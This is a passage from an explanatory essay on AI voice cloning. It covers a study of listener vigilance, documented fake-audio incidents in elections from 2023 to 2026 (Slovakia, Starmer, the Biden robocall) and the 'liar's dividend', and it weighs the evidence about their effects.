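Neil Kirk, a psychologist at Abertay University in Dundee, tested whether a short message could make people more careful about AI voices. He started from the premise that listeners tend to assume a voice is human, especially if it has a regional dialect, because they don't expect technology to be able to produce one. *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'* (Kirk, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 150 Scottish participants, who classified voices as human or AI.

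In the first experiment, Kirk (2025) tested messages about whether AI can produce Scottish accents and dialects. The materials posted online include one message that plays up this ability and one that plays it down. People who read that AI could do it convincingly gave significantly fewer "human" answers. In the second experiment, a warning about the risks of AI deception had no measurable effect on its own, but it did have one when combined with the message about what AI can do.

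The participants became more cautious but no better at telling real voices from AI ones, according to Abertay University. They were less likely to mistake an AI voice for a person, but they must also have doubted more real people. That can be a good tradeoff for someone deciding whether to send money, because a false alarm may lead only to an extra phone call, but it is worse for someone judging whether a recording of a politician is genuine.

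Williams warns that AI can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech. Her message is closer to the kind that worked in Kirk's study than to a bare warning, because it describes what the technology can do. But Kirk tested a message about accents, not about how little audio a clone needs, and his listeners were sorting voices rather than answering a frightening call.

Being more suspicious may not be enough to protect people in a real call. Participants in Heiding and colleagues' study were already wary, recognising human callers as human only 24–46% of the time, depending on the call. Yet more than a third of those who heard the sister's cloned voice said they would or might do as she asked. The researchers conclude that public campaigns should teach people to recognise manipulation rather than synthetic speech. Kirk wants banks and phone companies to tell customers how good AI voices have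 become. A campaign could do both, but teaching people to recognise manipulation seems more important for telephone fraud, because a scam works in much the same way whether the voice is human or synthetic.

A warning like Williams's would therefore probably do more good if it included instructions for checking the caller. A mother who has heard the warning may doubt any call from her daughter, including a real one. She also needs to know to hang up and ring her daughter's usual number.

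## What did fake audio do in the 2024 elections?

Williams does not appear to have commented publicly on any particular fake clip or election. The closest she has come is the unsigned remark about democracy on her Southampton project's page of 1 November 2023. By then two well-known fakes had circulated, one in Slovakia and one in Britain, but CCAIS mentions neither. She was due to give a public talk at an AI festival on 21–25 May 2024, the week Rishi Sunak called a general election. King's College London's notice for the talk, presumably written before Sunak's announcement, repeats her figure of three to five seconds and mentions telephone banking and film, but not voting.

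So Williams made no testable prediction about 2024. Many other people did, and four clips from the months before added to their alarm.

### The Slovak recording

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to tell the journalist Monika Tódová how he had bought votes in Roma villages. One early copy appeared on the Telegram channel of Štefan Harabin, a pro-Kremlin former justice minister, according to IPI's *Fake voices of Europe*. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* reports that a fact-checker at the news agency AFP concluded that over 100,000 people had seen it on Facebook and at least 30,000 on Instagram. Others received it in chain emails with a transcript.

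Šimečka and Tódová said the conversation never happened. The Dial describes the recording as crudely assembled from other recordings and edited with AI, and Tódová at first thought it was too silly for anyone to believe. But the recording was hard to rebut in time. Slovak law bans campaign announcements by politicians and the media in the last two days before a vote, and Meta's rule against manipulated media then covered only video, according to The Record's *UK opposition leader targeted by AI-generated fake audio smear*.

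Progressive Slovakia came second to the party of Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Some people called this the first election swung by a deepfake. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, argue that this story leaves out what had already made Slovak voters receptive to pro-Russian disinformation. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues instead that the clip played a key role in rousing disenchanted voters, but calls its analysis speculative because the data were lacking.

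The margin of victory supports de Nadal and Jančárik. Fico's party won by about 148,000 votes. To produce that margin by switching votes, the clip would have had to move about 74,000 people from Šimečka's party to Fico's, more than half of the audience AFP counted. If it instead brought out people who would not otherwise have voted, it would have needed about 148,000 of them, more than that entire audience. This makes a decisive effect unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because AFP's figures leave out email and Telegram. A smaller effect is quite possible, but nobody has measured it.

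### Keir Starmer, Sadiq Khan and the problem of proof

On 8 October 2023, as the Labour Party conference opened in Liverpool, an X account called El Borto posted a recording in which Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, seemed to swear at an aide over a forgotten iPad. It had over 1.5 million views within three days. Some news outlets reported it as real before withdrawing the story, according to *Shitposting meets Generative Artificial Intelligence and ‘deep fakes’*, an essay on the 2024 campaign by Southern, a political scientist at Liverpool.

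Labour sources and two Conservative MPs, including the security minister, Tom Tugendhat, said the Starmer clip was fake, but that was harder to prove. The detection company Reality Defender, working from a copy of a copy, told The Record that the audio was 75% likely to be manipulated. The Record also understood that a government analysis had confirmed it was fake. But *No evidence that audio clip of Keir Starmer ... is genuine* (Full Fact, 2023) reports that Tugendhat did not respond when asked for the basis of his claim. Mike Russell, an audio producer Full Fact consulted, found no AI glitches, and some of his tests suggested that the recording was real. But he could make extremely realistic clones of Starmer's voice himself, so the lack of glitches proved little.

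Full Fact could not tell whether the maker had used AI, ordinary editing or an impersonator, so The Record's headline calling the audio AI-generated goes beyond the published evidence. The best reason to disbelieve the clip was that it came from the account El Borto. The account's owner had earlier claimed to have an interview in which Starmer backed the death penalty, which he has always opposed, and had openly supported smearing him. Southern thinks the clip was plainly a joke, posted under a name and picture taken from *The Simpsons*, that spread beyond its intended audience.

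The fake audio did Starmer no visible harm. Labour was about 17 points ahead in the polls at the time and won the election nine months later.

Full Fact's *How to spot deepfake videos and AI audio* (2023) describes another clip, from November 2023, in which Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, appeared to say that "Remembrance weekend" should give way to a pro-Palestinian march. The clip spread on social media in the days before the march, which was due on Armistice Day. The Metropolitan Police looked into the clip and said it was not a criminal offence. Khan later said it had nearly caused serious disorder, according to a BBC report cited in *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, 2024), a survey of British attitudes.

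Far-right protesters did clash with police near the Cenotaph that day. But many of them had other reasons to come, and at the time Khan blamed the Home Secretary, Suella Braverman, who had publicly attacked the march. The clip may have brought some people out, but nobody knows how many. Nor has anyone shown publicly how it was made. Byline Times (2023) counted two clips targeting Labour politicians that autumn as AI-generated, but Full Fact's check of another Starmer clip, *Likely AI deepfake supposedly of Keir Starmer saying he hates Liverpool*, calls the Khan audio only a *suspected* deepfake.

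### The Biden robocall

The best-documented case is an automated call made to voters on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary. According to the BBC's *Should we fear an attack of the voice clones?*, a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to "save" their vote for the November election, although voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. Russell (2024), a Conservative MP, writes in *As half the world goes to the polls, AI deepfakes threaten democracy* that the call reportedly reached 5,000 to 25,000 voters.

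WIRED reported that researchers thought the caller had probably used ElevenLabs software. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's rival Dean Phillips, then admitted commissioning the call and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. A New Orleans magician, Paul Carpenter, told NBC News that Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording, and that it took him less than 20 minutes with ElevenLabs. This is the only one of the four cases in which the people responsible have explained how they did it.

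The American communications regulator responded by ruling that robocalls with AI-generated voices were illegal without the recipient's consent. It also fined Kramer $6 million, according to Newsio. The fine was for making the calls appear to come from the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, not for cloning Biden's voice. New Hampshire separately prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had refused to recognise it. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every charge.

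Biden won the primary easily, even though his name was not on the ballot and supporters had to write it in. No one knows how many people stayed at home because of the call.

Fake audio that tells supporters not to vote does not have to change anyone's opinion, which may be why others have tried it. The day before Pakistan's election in February 2024, a fake recording made the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan seem to call for a boycott, Logically Facts reports. Candidates backed by his party still won more seats than any other group. With his approval, the party had also used an AI clone of his voice to deliver speeches while he was in prison, so voters heard both authorised and unauthorised copies of it. In Argentina's 2023 presidential campaign, doctored audio instead made the footballer Lionel Messi seem to endorse Javier Milei, according to *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity,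 Control, Expression)*.

### The British election of July 2024

The fake audio that got attention in the British campaign was less advanced than the AI fakes that the National Cyber Security Centre had warned about and that AI experts had described to Byline Times as a major threat to the vote. An account called Men for Wes posted a clip in which Wes Streeting, Labour's health spokesman, seemed to call his colleague Diane Abbott a "silly woman". Southern thinks the account holder impersonated Streeting and spliced the audio into real footage. The day before the vote, another clip seemed to show Streeting being rude to a voter. Southern calls this a poor impression too, and Streeting called it a "shallow fake".

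Southern describes no forensic test, so these are judgements by ear, which are often wrong. But if she is right, a mimic with a phone did what people feared AI would do, and a rule against voice-cloning software would not have stopped him.

Sam Stockwell, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reviewed the 2024 elections for a parliamentary committee. His *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* (January 2025) reported no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods had meaningfully affected any result. He gave two reasons: there was little AI material compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who saw it mostly agreed with it already. As an example of an ordinary falsehood, Southern cites the Conservative claim that Labour planned a £2,000 tax rise. Conservatives kept repeating it long after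 fact-checkers had objected, and broadcasters carried it to far more people than most deepfakes reach.

A panel of experts convened by the government was similarly sceptical when it met in March 2024, before the campaign began. The panel's notes, published in the Government Office for Science's *Deepfakes and media literacy* (2025), report no clear evidence that deepfakes were common in Britain or a serious risk to elections, or that disinformation of any kind had much effect on how people vote. One reason for the lack of evidence was that researchers struggle to establish why people vote as they do.

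The lack of evidence that fake audio affected voting is only partly reassuring, because small effects are hard to detect. Pollsters would probably notice if a clip swayed several per cent of voters, and nothing like that seems to have happened. They would not notice if a few hundred people stayed at home in one marginal seat. Stockwell thinks local contests are more exposed, because voters have less fixed opinions about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching. He also expects fake calls saying that polling stations are closed. BCS, the professional body for computing, found no good evidence that deepfakes had affected British elections, but it did find a consensus that they could disrupt them.

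Some harms are unrelated to the election result. Stockwell reports that people made deepfake pornography of female politicians, many of whom said it had distressed them, and he worries that it will discourage women from standing. This harm is serious, but it comes from fake images, so it is little evidence about cloned voices. He also describes a candidate whose profile picture looked as if AI had edited it. A rumour spread that the man did not exist, and he received online abuse. There was no deepfake in this case, but people were suspicious because they had heard so much about deepfakes.

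So the warnings about the national result were overstated. The reasons to take fake audio seriously are its risks to public order, as with Khan, to small contests that nobody studies closely, and to trust.

### The liar's dividend

Once voters know that voices can be copied, a politician caught on a genuine recording can say it is a fake. In a 2019 article, the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. In their paper on the original listening game, Müller and colleagues, including Williams, cite Chesney and Citron and warn that "a severe trust issue may follow" if people cannot tell real speech from generated speech. The paper does not discuss elections, but it comes closer to describing the problem than anything else Williams has co-written.

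In April 2023, for example, Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, dismissed as fabrications two leaked recordings in which he seemed to criticise his own party. Experts who examined them for the news site Rest of World judged the second authentic but could not settle whether the first was. People can use the same excuse in court, where deepfakes are an "increasingly plausible defence" against voice evidence, according to the University of York.

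Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested how well it works for politicians to call a real scandal fake, in five survey experiments with over 15,000 Americans. Participants read about or watched a real politician's scandal, then read a made-up response from the politician. Calling the story fake won back some support when the scandal had been reported in writing, and helped more than apologising or staying silent. It mostly failed when people had seen a video. The researchers did not test audio on its own, but a recording gives people more to go on than a written report and less than a video, so the benefit of calling real audio fake may fall somewhere between the two.

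Chesney and Citron expected the dividend to grow as the public learned more about deepfakes, so it is a problem for anyone who issues warnings, including Williams. Sam Jeffers of Who Targets Me, a group that monitors political advertising, told the BBC in early 2024 that warnings about AI could "cause people to lose faith in things they can trust". The government's experts also thought that awareness of deepfakes could lower trust in the media and government. They cited an experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick, who showed about 2,000 British people a deepfake video of Barack Obama. The video left many viewers uncertain rather than deceived, and the uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less.

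Sippy concludes nearly the opposite from her survey, that people might need to be more sceptical. Ninety per cent of respondents were concerned about deepfakes, yet people still had relatively high trust that what they saw online was genuine. Both findings can be true, because people can believe too many fakes and also doubt too many real recordings. A general warning may reduce one mistake while increasing the other, as Kirk's message about AI accents did. The drop in listeners' accuracy on genuine speech between 2021 and 2026 may be a sign of this, though better fakes could also explain it.

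A more specific warning should do less harm. Voters cannot hang up and call the politician back, but they can ask who posted a recording first, what else that account has posted, and whether anyone else was in the room. The answers to those questions cast doubt on the Starmer clip when the audio analysis was inconclusive, and the same questions would help show that a real recording is genuine.

### Elections in 2025 and 2026

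More than 100 national elections were due in 2025, according to *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025), and the tools had improved quickly since the year before. The prominent fakes since then have mostly been videos that include a cloned voice. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a video imitating a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won by a landslide. In Britain, a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman announcing that he was changing parties. *Democracy in the age of deepfakes* (Luck) reports that Freeman told LBC such videos could "distort, disrupt and corrupt" democracy. Full Fact is campaigning for changes to the Representation of the People Bill to deal with them.

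In the United States, parties began to publish fakes under their own names. In October 2025 the Republican committee for Senate elections released a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, speaking words he had said to a reporter, but not on camera. A month later the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia in the 2026 midterms, published a fake of Jon Ossoff, the Democrat who held the seat, saying that he had only ever seen a farm on Instagram. Ossoff had never said this.

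The dispute over an advertisement like this is whether a campaign may fake an opponent's speech, and how clearly it has to label the fake. Nobody needs a detector to find out who made it. The midterms took place on 3 November 2026, and it is too early to say whether fake audio or video affected any race. The Turing Institute's first assessment of the British election took about two months, and that was a smaller vote with fewer contests to check.
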